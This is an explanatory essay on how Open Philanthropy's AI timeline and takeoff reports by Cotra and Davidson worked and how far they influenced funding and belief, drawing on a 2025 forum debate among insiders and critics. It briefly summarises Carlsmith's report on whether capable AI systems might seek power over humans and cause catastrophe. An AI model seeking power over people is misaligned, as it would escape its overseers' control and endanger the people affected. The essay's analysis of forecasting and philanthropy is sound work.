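# How Open Philanthropy's AI forecast reports influenced other funders, researchers and policymakers

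## What the reports said and what would count as influence

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and the prevention of global catastrophes. Between 2020 and 2023 its employees published several long reports on when artificial intelligence might transform the world and how fast the change would go once it began. The two best known are Ajeya Cotra's forecast from "biological anchors" and Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff". Such reports can guide a foundation's own spending and also change what other donors, researchers and officials believe and do. It isn't obvious which effect was larger in Open Philanthropy's case.

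The foundation chose AI as a cause well before either report and began making AI grants around 2015 and 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff* (2024) recounts that in 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, argued that "transformative AI" (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, was small, and Open Philanthropy was a large part of it. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimated that the foundation had $20 billion across its causes and "probably the majority of money in the field".

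The reports came out of what the foundation called worldview investigations, which were research on large, disputed questions whose answers bear on how it should divide its money. An Open Philanthropy newsletter from 2021 lists several finished reports of this kind among the year's work. The foundation's own staff wrote them. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in early 2021, Cotra said she worked on cause prioritization and AI. She was by then trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove, meaning the least valuable grant that a donor concerned with the far future would still make. Outsiders helped with the software. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, programmed Davidson's model, and Ought, which makes forecasting tools, connected its platform to Cotra's. Open Philanthropy says it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff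 often disagree, so "Open Philanthropy thought 2050" is a simplification.

### The biological anchors report

Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted the result, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), that September on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI. In this field, "timelines" means a person's probabilities for the year in which such AI will arrive. Cotra asked in which year somebody would be able and willing to pay for the computation needed to train it, which is a narrower question than when it will arrive. She warned that many of the numbers were still in flux and asked readers not to spread the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

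Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. To estimate how many a transformative model would need, Cotra started from the human brain, reasoning that it proves general intelligence can run on a finite amount of computation. She estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a median of 10¹⁵. A machine built with 2020 methods would probably be less efficient, so she multiplied by ten. As a rough check, she compared existing systems with animals. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the program about as sophisticated as a bee.

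Training a model takes far more computation than running it. A network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters, and Cotra used published findings on how much data networks of different sizes need to estimate that it would require roughly 10¹³ training examples. If each example takes the model one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP; her full distributions centre on 10³⁰. But an example may last much longer, because a model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone can tell whether it did well, whereas a model guessing the next word gets feedback at once. Cotra called the length of an example the effective horizon and let it range from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years. She named it as her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone makes the answer vary by a factor of a billion.

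She therefore split the brain-sized network into three cases by horizon and added three comparisons that work differently. She gave each of the six a weight, which is the probability that it describes the route to a transformative model that needs the least compute. For the three network anchors below, the range is 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the horizon in seconds.

| Anchor | What it compares training to | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
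|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | about 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³⁰ to 10³³ | 20% |
| Network, medium horizon | The same, 1,000 to a million seconds | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | The same, a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³ | 10% |
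| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor got little weight because it implies that transformative AI was already within reach, or nearly so, in 2020, when neural networks had few major economic uses. The evolution anchor rests on the pessimistic assumption that researchers can do little better than rerun natural selection from a very primitive start.

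Three trends then determine what somebody can afford. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which she called the least robust forecast in the report. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double about every two years until 2040. Spending would then grow more slowly towards a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy, which she based on comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years. OpenAI had measured a halving every 16 months on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but Cotra expected slower gains on a goal that researchers could not optimise for so directly. Hadshar points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra spent very little time on the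 algorithmic forecast.

Put together, the relation is:

P(Y) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pr[ Rᵢ ÷ Aᵢ(Y) ≤ H(Y) × S(Y) ]

Here P(Y) is the probability that a transformative model is affordable by year Y, wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and Rᵢ is the computation that anchor i requires with 2020 algorithms. Aᵢ(Y) is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, H(Y) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and S(Y) is the number of dollars the biggest spender will put into one training run. The left side of the inequality falls over time while the right side rises, and the model becomes affordable in the year they cross. Because Rᵢ is a probability distribution, the output is a curve of probability rising over time. It can't pass 90%, because a tenth of the weight is on "none of these".

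As a simplified case, suppose that every two and a half years after 2025 the price of computation halves, while spending and algorithmic efficiency each double. The effective computation of the largest training run then grows eightfold every two and a half years, and about a billionfold by 2050, ignoring any limits on growth. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain then moves the forecast date by less than three years, whereas an error in the horizon can move it by twenty-five.

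The dates in circulation differ because they answer slightly different questions. Cotra's weighted curve reaches 50% in 2052, the year by which somebody is as likely as not to be able and willing to pay for the training run. Hadshar gives the same curve as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra then considered why transformative AI itself might come later than the affordable run (shortages of data, problems of reliability, regulation) or earlier (some cheaper route, or a lopsided system that is superhuman at a few important things). She judged that these roughly cancelled and rounded to 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, repeats that median and adds the report's figure for 2036, about 15%. Davidson quotes 2053 for the same framework. A year or three hardly matters here, given that Cotra's own range of plausible medians ran from 2040 to 2080.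 Anyone who attributes 2040 to her as a central estimate is using the 2022 revision. (The date has aged worse than the premises, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten.)

### The takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution over training requirements but let AI itself speed up the three trends whose pace she had set from outside the model. His new question was how many years would pass between the point at which AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could take over all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority, so the measure tracks what AI can do rather than how widely it has been adopted. Davidson admits that the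 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI that reached the 100% threshold would be at least AGI, which he defines as AI able to do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional.

His central quantity is effective compute, which folds better algorithms into the count of operations:

effective compute = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute adjusts for software efficiency, so if software in 2025 is ten times as efficient as in 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of tasks, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly this gap, measured in orders of magnitude, divided by the yearly growth in the effective compute of the largest training run. He estimated that with human effort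 alone, this would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years to cross.

AI shortens this period by speeding up AI research. Davidson borrowed growth models from economics in which each doubling of quality takes more research effort than the last. He combined them with models of automation in which machines take over tasks one after another while the remaining human tasks slow progress. As AI does more of the work of designing algorithms and chips, both improve faster, and the resulting AI can do still more of that work. Investment rises at the same time. Modelling human investment more carefully had lengthened the estimate from eight years to about twelve, and adding automation cut it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from his ranges of uncertainty. The median was 2.9 years, with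 a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. His own estimate, which allowed for what the model leaves out, had a similar median of three years but wider tails. He thought going from AGI to AI far beyond human ability would probably take less than a year.

The same framework moves the median date for AGI ten years earlier, to 2043. It also implies that if AGI is easier to build than Davidson supposed, it will arrive sooner and takeoff will be faster, because the gap between 20% and 100% automation will be smaller. The framework assumes smooth progress within the existing approach to AI, leaves out data as an input, and ignores delays between building a system and using it.

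Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* lists several reasons a funder or government would care about the speed of takeoff. A fast takeoff leaves less time to respond after clear warnings. It also shortens the period in which researchers can test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that a single company or state ends up far ahead. Each of these is relevant to decisions about what to pay for and when.

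Four other staff reports supply parts of the argument. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report uses four methods to estimate how much computation would match the human brain, and Cotra built on it. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which circulated in 2021 and came out in shorter form in 2023, examines whether highly capable systems might seek power over humans and cause a catastrophe. Davidson's "semi-informative priors" report (2021) forecasts AI's arrival from the record of other research efforts, without considering the technical details of AI. His report on explosive growth (2021) examines whether AI able to replace workers in most jobs could, by 2100, raise economic growth to about ten times the 2% a year typical of rich countries.

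### Five levels of influence

Calling these reports "influential" can mean at least five things: that people came across them, cited them, used them as an input, changed their beliefs because of them, or changed a decision because of them. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

Exposure means only that someone saw or heard the content. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a long interview with Cotra for a podcast on AI safety research, exposed its audience to the model's structure and to her views on how the estimates should shape behaviour. An audience figure for such an interview would show the maximum number of people it could have influenced, but not how many it did.

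Citations are easier to count, but the count is easy to misread. More than a hundred posts and comments link to Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*. They include Cotra's own update, several essays by Karnofsky, some rebuttals, and Davidson's summary of his takeoff model, which appears twice because he posted it on two forums.

A report is used as an input when someone's calculation or document depends on a number or method from it, so that changing the report would change the result. For example, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with price and spending forecasts from a 2022 tournament, which moved its median date for transformative AI to about 2090. With these inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the forecasters themselves gave less than 4%, using a strict definition based on economic growth. So a model can be used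 as an input even if no one involved believes its output.

Changed belief requires that a person's view shifted because of the report. The shift can be in how they reason about timelines or in the date they expect. One reader, commenting on Cotra's post, called it the best thing ever written on AI timelines and wanted all discussion of the subject to start there, but thought her estimate of training requirements was substantially too high. The report strongly influenced how this reader reasoned but had almost no influence on their date. The opposite case is deference, in which a person adopts someone else's estimate instead of forming their own. When Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040, people who had deferred to her had a reason to move too, but people who had run the model with their own inputs did not, unless her reasons persuaded them.

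Of the levels of influence, a changed decision matters most and is the hardest to document. A grant, a career choice or a clause in a regulation usually has several causes, and few people record which one was decisive. Influence can also reach a decision without passing through the other levels in order. An official can copy a threshold from a colleague's memo without having heard of Cotra, and a scientist can take an AI safety job that a funder created without having any particular view about 2050.

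### Independent citations and the missing comparison

A citation counts as independent if its author was neither employed nor funded by Open Philanthropy. The case of Epoch shows why this restriction is needed. In June 2022 an Epoch staff member published *Grokking Bioanchors*, an illustrated guide to Cotra's report. The guide mentions, as an anecdote, that people in AI governance were already using her results. Cotra gave detailed feedback on it, and Open Philanthropy made a grant to Epoch that same month. Open Philanthropy's grant page *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* lists a later $188,558 for work under the same heading as the foundation's own reports, along with general support of $1,960,000 and $6,922,565. None of this suggests bad faith, and the guide may well be right. But a foundation tends to fund people who already share its outlook, its grantees hear about its research through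 their work, and some are paid to extend that research. They would probably cite the report even if it had persuaded nobody outside that group. Former employees raise a similar problem because they may be citing views they helped to form.

Some cases fall in between. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner for feedback, and all three later published their own forecasts. Whatever their funding, people who commented on a draft are closer to collaborators than to readers who were persuaded by the report.

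However, if Open Philanthropy really did supply most of the money in AI safety, a filter that excludes everyone it funded leaves out much of the field, including people the reports did persuade. Independent citations therefore give a minimum for how far the ideas spread, and citation counts can't show how much further they went.

Even when ideas clearly spread from the reports, their counterfactual influence is uncertain. That influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the reports, and no one can observe the latter. The main rival explanation is progress in AI itself. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, a few months before Cotra's draft, and ChatGPT came out about two months before Davidson published. A donor who began to worry about AI in early 2023 had an obvious reason to do so without reading either report. Davidson also credits Carl Shulman, an independent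 researcher, with many of the core ideas, which might have reached the same readers by some other path, perhaps a few years later. In that case, the reports would still have had an effect, by spreading the ideas sooner.

### Persuasion or budgeting

If the reports worked mainly by persuasion, there should be evidence that they influenced people with no financial tie to the foundation. Other donors would cite Cotra's or Davidson's estimates as reasons to enter the field or spend sooner. Readers' timelines would shift more than those of similar people who had not read the reports, and would shift after publication rather than after the release of the next impressive chatbot. People would also repeat distinctive details, such as the 20%-to-100% definition of takeoff, which someone who came to the same worry independently would be unlikely to reproduce. There should also be signs of effort to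 reach outsiders, and there are some. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) summarised Cotra's report for lay readers and called it the forecast he found most informative. He wrote a further defence for sceptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

If the reports worked mainly as budget tools, the foundation's spending on AI should change in size, timing or direction after a report, for reasons given in the report, while outsiders' beliefs change little. Its staff would focus on getting the answer right for their own use. There are signs of this too. Cotra asked readers not to broadcast her charts, and she went on to study the value of the foundation's last dollar. *Biological Anchors* described her report as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) announces $225,000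 in prizes for essays that might change the foundation's own views on AI timelines and risk, which would make little sense if the foundation only wanted to persuade others. But intentions are weak evidence of what the reports did, and people still disagree about what the intentions were. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* denies that promoting beliefs was ever a goal.

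Cotra's forecast was close to Karnofsky's earlier one, which counts against the simplest version of the budget story. In 2016, when Karnofsky set out the case for funding AI work, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Four years later, after a very large modelling exercise, Cotra put it at about 15%. If the foundation needed only to know that the probability was not negligible, Karnofsky's estimate was already enough. Cotra's report could still have changed how much the foundation spent or how much it held back for later, but evidence of that would have to come from the grants themselves.

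The two readings are also hard to distinguish. A foundation that provides most of a field's money can hire and make grants based on its own report, and so fill the field with people who work from its assumptions, without changing any of their minds. To an outsider a few years later, this looks a lot like persuasion. To tell the two apart, one would need to know what these people believed before the foundation hired or funded them.

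## What insiders and critics say the reports did

The people who gave out Open Philanthropy's money, advised on it or asked for it are best placed to say whether the forecasts guided how it was spent. Most of their statements come from a long argument in December 2025, when nearly everyone involved had a record to defend. A few statements from earlier years have less of that problem.

### What staff said at the time

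In 2016 Karnofsky published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why the foundation was about to give AI so much attention. He wrote that his estimate of a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was important to ranking the cause as highly as the foundation planned to. Without it, AI "would probably still be a focus area", but a lower priority. So a forecast did influence the budget, according to someone who helped set it, but he made that forecast four years before Cotra posted her report. An extract in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* names Dario Amodei (now the head of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most. All three were close friends of his and fairly junior researchers. He admitted that they weren't a representative sample and that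 relying on them was risky.

Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 AXRP interview that her work addressed the question that mattered most to the foundation, which was whether anyone could make a convincing case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the foundation would put more money into AI relative to other existential risks, and more into existential risks relative to its other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because it would have a fair idea of which institutions would build the technology and what kind of system they would train.

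She thought the foundation would have changed more if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years. It would have moved towards slow work, such as reaching high school students, influencing political parties and spreading the principles of effective altruism (a movement, closely tied to Open Philanthropy, that tries to work out how to do the most good). It would have talked less about AI, and its audience would have been people whose children might become AI researchers, rather than the researchers of 2021.

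She found a plausible route, and she said the foundation had already been acting on the assumption that one existed. Her report was therefore a check that could have redirected a good deal of money but did not. The report still informed a decision, although the grants alone would not show it.

In a November 2021 essay on "bounding, not pinpointing", Karnofsky described how he used the report. He agreed with most of the criticism he had heard. Cotra's model works as if somebody will build transformative AI by brute trial and error on very long tasks, which he thought unlikely. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually broaden. The model also treats computation as the only serious obstacle. Climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature before giving a best guess, whereas Cotra left out factors that were almost certain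 to matter. He therefore didn't treat her median as the most likely date.

He used her work to limit which estimates he could take seriously. By her figures, somebody could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and developers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100, somebody could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have performed. Anyone who still thought transformative AI was unlikely by those dates would have to explain what was holding it up.

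| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky said these beliefs rested largely on Cotra's analysis. Yet the 2036 figure is close to the one he had published in 2016, and in 2025 he recalled holding broadly the same views for several years before the essay. If he remembers correctly, her work gave him better reasons for his views but barely changed his numbers. He mainly wanted to decide how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history, and even ranges this wide are enough for that. But the range of views he could sympathise with did not include thinking transformative AI more likely than not by 2036, and the treatment of people who thought so became the main complaint four years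 later.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI safety, which sought and received money from Open Philanthropy. On 20 December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and asked people with inside knowledge to correct him. He believed the foundation had held two bad estimates. One was a median of 30 years or more until AGI, for which he cited Cotra's report. The other was a probability of 10% or less that AI would ruin humanity, for which he cited Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which gave about 5%. He charged that these beliefs controlled the funding and that the foundation promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

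As direct evidence, he said he remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those premises. He gave no names or date.

Yudkowsky was strict about what would change his mind. He wanted cases from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in which people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of ruin had real power over large sums, or in which the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate, forum posts by mid-level employees, or public statements that conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He excluded such statements because he saw them as part of the damage. That exclusion rules out Karnofsky's 2016 post, which is the best document the other side has.

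Matthew Barnett, formerly a researcher at Epoch, objected that Cotra had forecast software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, rather than AGI in the usual loose sense. He thought a median of about 2050 for that was still reasonable. "AGI in 30 years" is therefore a poor summary of what she wrote, but his objection doesn't answer the charge, since a funder could have misused the date under either definition.

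### Whether a 30-year median steered the grants

The longest reply to Yudkowsky appears to come from Rohin Shah, who did his PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, and then joined DeepMind to work on AGI safety. Shah agreed that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the foundation in about 2020, they would be a median AI timeline of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He had some knowledge of this beyond the public record. But he doubted that these beliefs made much difference to its grants for technical research. In his experience, people nearly always want to act on the scenarios in which AI comes early or the risk is high, because those are easier to influence.

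Buck Shlegeris made the same argument in more detail. He runs Redwood Research, a safety organisation that the foundation has funded. He thought most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, and that many of its staff had median forecasts of under 30 years anyway. He thought the AI grants would have looked very different if staff had simply done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years away. In support, he quoted only one piece of writing from the period, the 2016 passage.

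As a made-up example, suppose a funder gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving within 15 years, and thinks a grant made today would do eight times as much good if AI arrives by then as if it arrives later. The early case then contributes 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 units of expected good, and the late case 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. This funder should choose its grants mainly for the early case, even if its median forecast for AI's arrival is decades away.

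But the date still matters in this example, because if the funder raised its estimate of the chance of early arrival from 15% to 50%, the grant's value would rise from 2.05 units to 4.5. The funder would still choose the same kind of grant, but it would have a much stronger case for taking money from other causes to make more of them. Shlegeris and Shah gave good reasons to think the 30-year median had little effect on which research the foundation supported, but neither showed that it had little effect on how much the foundation spent on AI, or how quickly. Shah confined his claim to technical research. He said he didn't know how willing the foundation was to fund communications work, though he didn't recall many such projects being ready for money in 2020.

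Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work between 2016 and 2022, also replied. He said he had spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years, and whether it was already doing the most important of those things. He thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgency. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full probability distribution over its future price.

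Karnofsky then made an admission that helps Yudkowsky more than it helps the foundation. He said that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more aggressive funding of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) and less effort on policy, and that they commonly felt the foundation should give money away as fast as it could. He thought that following this advice would often have produced worse results, and said he would think so even if AGI were a year away. The people with short timelines didn't get their way on spending, and Karnofsky put this down to judgement about grants rather than to a late median forecast. He may well be right, but the two are hard to separate from outside, because a person who expects more time also has more reason to be patient with money.

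Concerns about reputation may also have affected MIRI's funding. According to one commenter, the foundation said in its write-up of a grant to MIRI that it could have chosen any sum between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and that it chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics interviewed by the foundation dismissed MIRI's people as cranks, and that the foundation feared for its credibility. If so, these concerns reduced MIRI's grant by up to $1 million, and they would have applied whatever date Cotra forecast.

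### Whether the foundation meant to persuade

Shah denied that Open Philanthropy aimed to promote its beliefs. He said it published the reports to advance the discussion, and pointed out that their conclusions differed. Davidson's semi-informative priors report implied a significantly later date than Cotra's, while his takeoff model implied a significantly earlier one. Shah also recalled a meeting during his time at Berkeley when he asked someone from the foundation what they believed about some question. The person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was far too opinionated to be swayed.

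Yudkowsky remembers staff explaining which beliefs a grantee would have to satisfy, while Shah remembers them refusing to reveal any. Both could be accurate, since the conversations involved different organisations and perhaps different staff. A policy of discretion couldn't have protected grantees for long, because after September 2020 anyone could read Cotra's report to learn what a well-regarded Open Philanthropy employee thought about timelines. Shah allowed that researchers may have conformed anyway, and said that some communities deferred to the foundation a lot. He attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to their control of money, and thought people on LessWrong deferred to Yudkowsky in much the same way.

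Cotra told Filan in 2021 that a good case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was "both decision relevant and persuasion relevant". If the foundation merely suspected that AI might come soon, she explained, it couldn't persuade the people it wanted to bring into the field. By her account, then, one use of the report was to convince others, which is in tension with the claim that persuasion was never a goal. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shah, because the belief Cotra wanted to spread was that AI might well come within 20 years. Nobody has produced a statement from that period in which the staff set out to convince people that it would take 30 years.

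On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky used the foundation's reports to argue to outsiders that AI could transform the world this century. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he told readers that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the technical reports he relied on and that he was its co-chief executive. He also expected readers to wonder why, if all this was true, more people weren't discussing it. Luke Muehlhauser, also at the foundation, called public argumentation a small part of what concrete progress requires. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited people who had worked behind the scenes for years, but noted that writings on AI risk had influenced many of them years earlier.

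Yudkowsky also accused the foundation of promoting a late date over earlier ones. One commenter partly supported him, recalling a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it treated as senior advisers. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep that confidential, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, some people close to the foundation deliberately kept early estimates from the public. It doesn't show that they still did so in 2020, and another commenter recalled that Cotra's report noted in footnotes that advisers she respected expected AI sooner than she did.

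The takeoff model is a better test, because it moved the date earlier and appeared two months after ChatGPT. Shah thought a large, dysfunctional organisation could never have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a long report in two months. A commenter who had helped with the engineering said Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, spent a year adding features and responding to feedback, and had an essentially final version well before ChatGPT's release. These accounts are fairly strong evidence against the suspicion that the foundation held the model back until short timelines were respectable. The commenter's account also means that for most of 2022 the foundation's best-known published date was 2050, while one of its staff had an unpublished model that pointed to an earlier date.

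Owen Cotton-Barratt, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the foundation also funded, read the reports more charitably in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had seen them as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public so that others could respond. He found it "kinda" confounding that the writers worked for a big funder, but that seemed minor to him compared with the benefit of having the arguments in the open. Yudkowsky accepted that the writers were earnest, but complained that they had let what pleased their funders and friends influence their beliefs about timelines, and hadn't recognised how hard that is to avoid.

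Another commenter, who had met Open Philanthropy staff only a few times and briefly, wondered whether much of the foundation's work was meant to convince outside sceptics that what it did was legitimate. This person wrote that this could have biased the foundation's thinking, but that if things had gone better it might also have "gotten further billionaires on board". The idea has some support from Cotra's remark about persuasion and Karnofsky's essays for lay readers, but it fits less well with Cotra's request that people not circulate her charts widely. The comment is very weak evidence of what the reports achieved, because it is a guess about motive that names no donor, and its wording even implies that no further billionaires joined.

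### Which way the reports pushed readers

Yudkowsky used an analogy to explain why he thought a cautious forecast could do harm. A ship has struck an iceberg, and one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. A few people are starting to listen when a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces that, according to his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. He may be sincere, and his forecast may even alarm someone who hadn't thought about sinking at all, but the people who were heading for the lifeboats sit down again.

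Shlegeris said that the foundation had put its reputation behind getting others to plan for the possibility of AI within 30 years. Yudkowsky answered that whether this excused the man in the suit depended on what the passengers would have done without him, and he wasn't convinced that they would have done even less. He thought that only ChatGPT got people to act, and that the foundation's views slowed them down from then on. Shlegeris replied that the analogy leaves out what the man was doing. He considered Open Philanthropy one of the main organisations acting on the possibility that the ship would sink sooner.

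The commenter who mentioned the billionaires thought people's timelines had been longer than Yudkowsky supposed. The commenter said that many people around effective altruism in 2020 expected AI even later than Cotra did, and that her report moved them in the right direction by making a fairly strong case against putting much probability on dates after 2100. The commenter otherwise tends to side with Yudkowsky, and considers people with a 10% estimate of AI ruin "biased beyond hope". Karnofsky similarly said that the foundation's position had felt like a big bet on early AI compared with what most people implicitly believed.

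Both accounts can be true, because a reader who trusted the report's median of 2050 would have become less alarmed if they had expected AI sooner and more alarmed if they had expected it later. Cotra told Filan that people talking about timelines tended to fall into two clusters, one expecting AI any day now and the other expecting it in perhaps 70 years, and that her report gave reasons for a single peak of probability in between. She also thought that older forecasts based on the brain had put too much probability on the years from 2020 to 2030.

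The best evidence about the first cluster came from a reply meant to refute Yudkowsky. Toby Ord, a philosopher who was also at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a 2017 exercise in which he and seven colleagues each drew a curve of their beliefs about when AGI would arrive. He gives their medians in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord was showing that "Oxford" had not believed in a 30-year median, but his figures also show that six of the eight expected AGI before 2036. If they still believed that in 2020, any of them who deferred to Cotra would have moved their date about 15 years later. William MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism and several organisations that Open Philanthropy has supported, thought that people in the foundation's own circle also generally expected AI sooner than her report forecast.

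People outside these circles expected advanced AI much later. Yudkowsky had suggested that a funder that selects and pays its researchers tends to hear what it wants to hear, even from forecasters it hires. A commenter answered with figures from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Cotra had forecast that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. The superforecasters, asked two years after her report, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy by agreeing with it, they would have given far higher numbers. Yudkowsky replied that they might have sensed that the foundation wanted them to disagree with it by predicting later dates and lower risk. He pointed to its 2023 essay contest, where he said all the money went to arguments of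 that kind. But he said he should put more weight on the possibility that the superforecasters were honest and simply bad at forecasting AI.

The superforecasters' figures suggest that the report would have made AI seem more urgent to almost anyone who wasn't already in the field. Such people far outnumbered researchers with medians in the 2030s, so if both groups had read and believed the report, many more people would have become more worried about timing than less. But a long technical draft on LessWrong mostly reached people who already cared about AI, and they were the ones deciding what to work on. Yudkowsky's worry makes most sense for them, though he gave no example of someone who had expected AI soon, read Cotra and slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did describe the report's effect on him, said that changing the inputs in her spreadsheet had shifted his intuitions and left him with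 a median of about 2030.

It's also unclear which earlier estimate the foundation should have promoted instead. Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had made comparably specific forecasts that now look better than his, though he credited Kokotajlo with one. In a long 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's method rested on false premises and gave dates that were too late, but he offered no dates of his own. The closest things to a forecast that anyone could find from him were a not very serious bet in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and a tweet in December 2022 about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. He replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. That is a fair defence of his own conduct, but the scarcity of better estimates weakens the charge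 that the foundation drowned them out.

### What memory can settle

Several of these statements go against the speaker's interest, which makes them easier to believe. Shah, who defended the foundation, accepted the points about the 30-year median and the deference. Karnofsky said he now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, so his earlier timelines might count as bad. MacAskill volunteered that he had been wrong about timelines in 2017. Memories are also more reliable when they match something written at the time. Such records support the most important point in the foundation's favour, that it was acting on a 10% chance of early AI years before Cotra's report.

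These accounts are less reliable on details. MacAskill made a harmless error in remembering Ord's 2017 median as 15 years; Ord, who had the curves in front of him, gave 2034, or 17 years. Yudkowsky claimed that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If he meant the 2022 tournament, his error was larger, since according to another commenter the published tables imply at least 5%. Searching the records can also mislead. One participant reported finding no sign among Open Philanthropy's grants that it had paid for Steinhardt's AI forecasting project. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the money had gone straight to the forecasting company he used.

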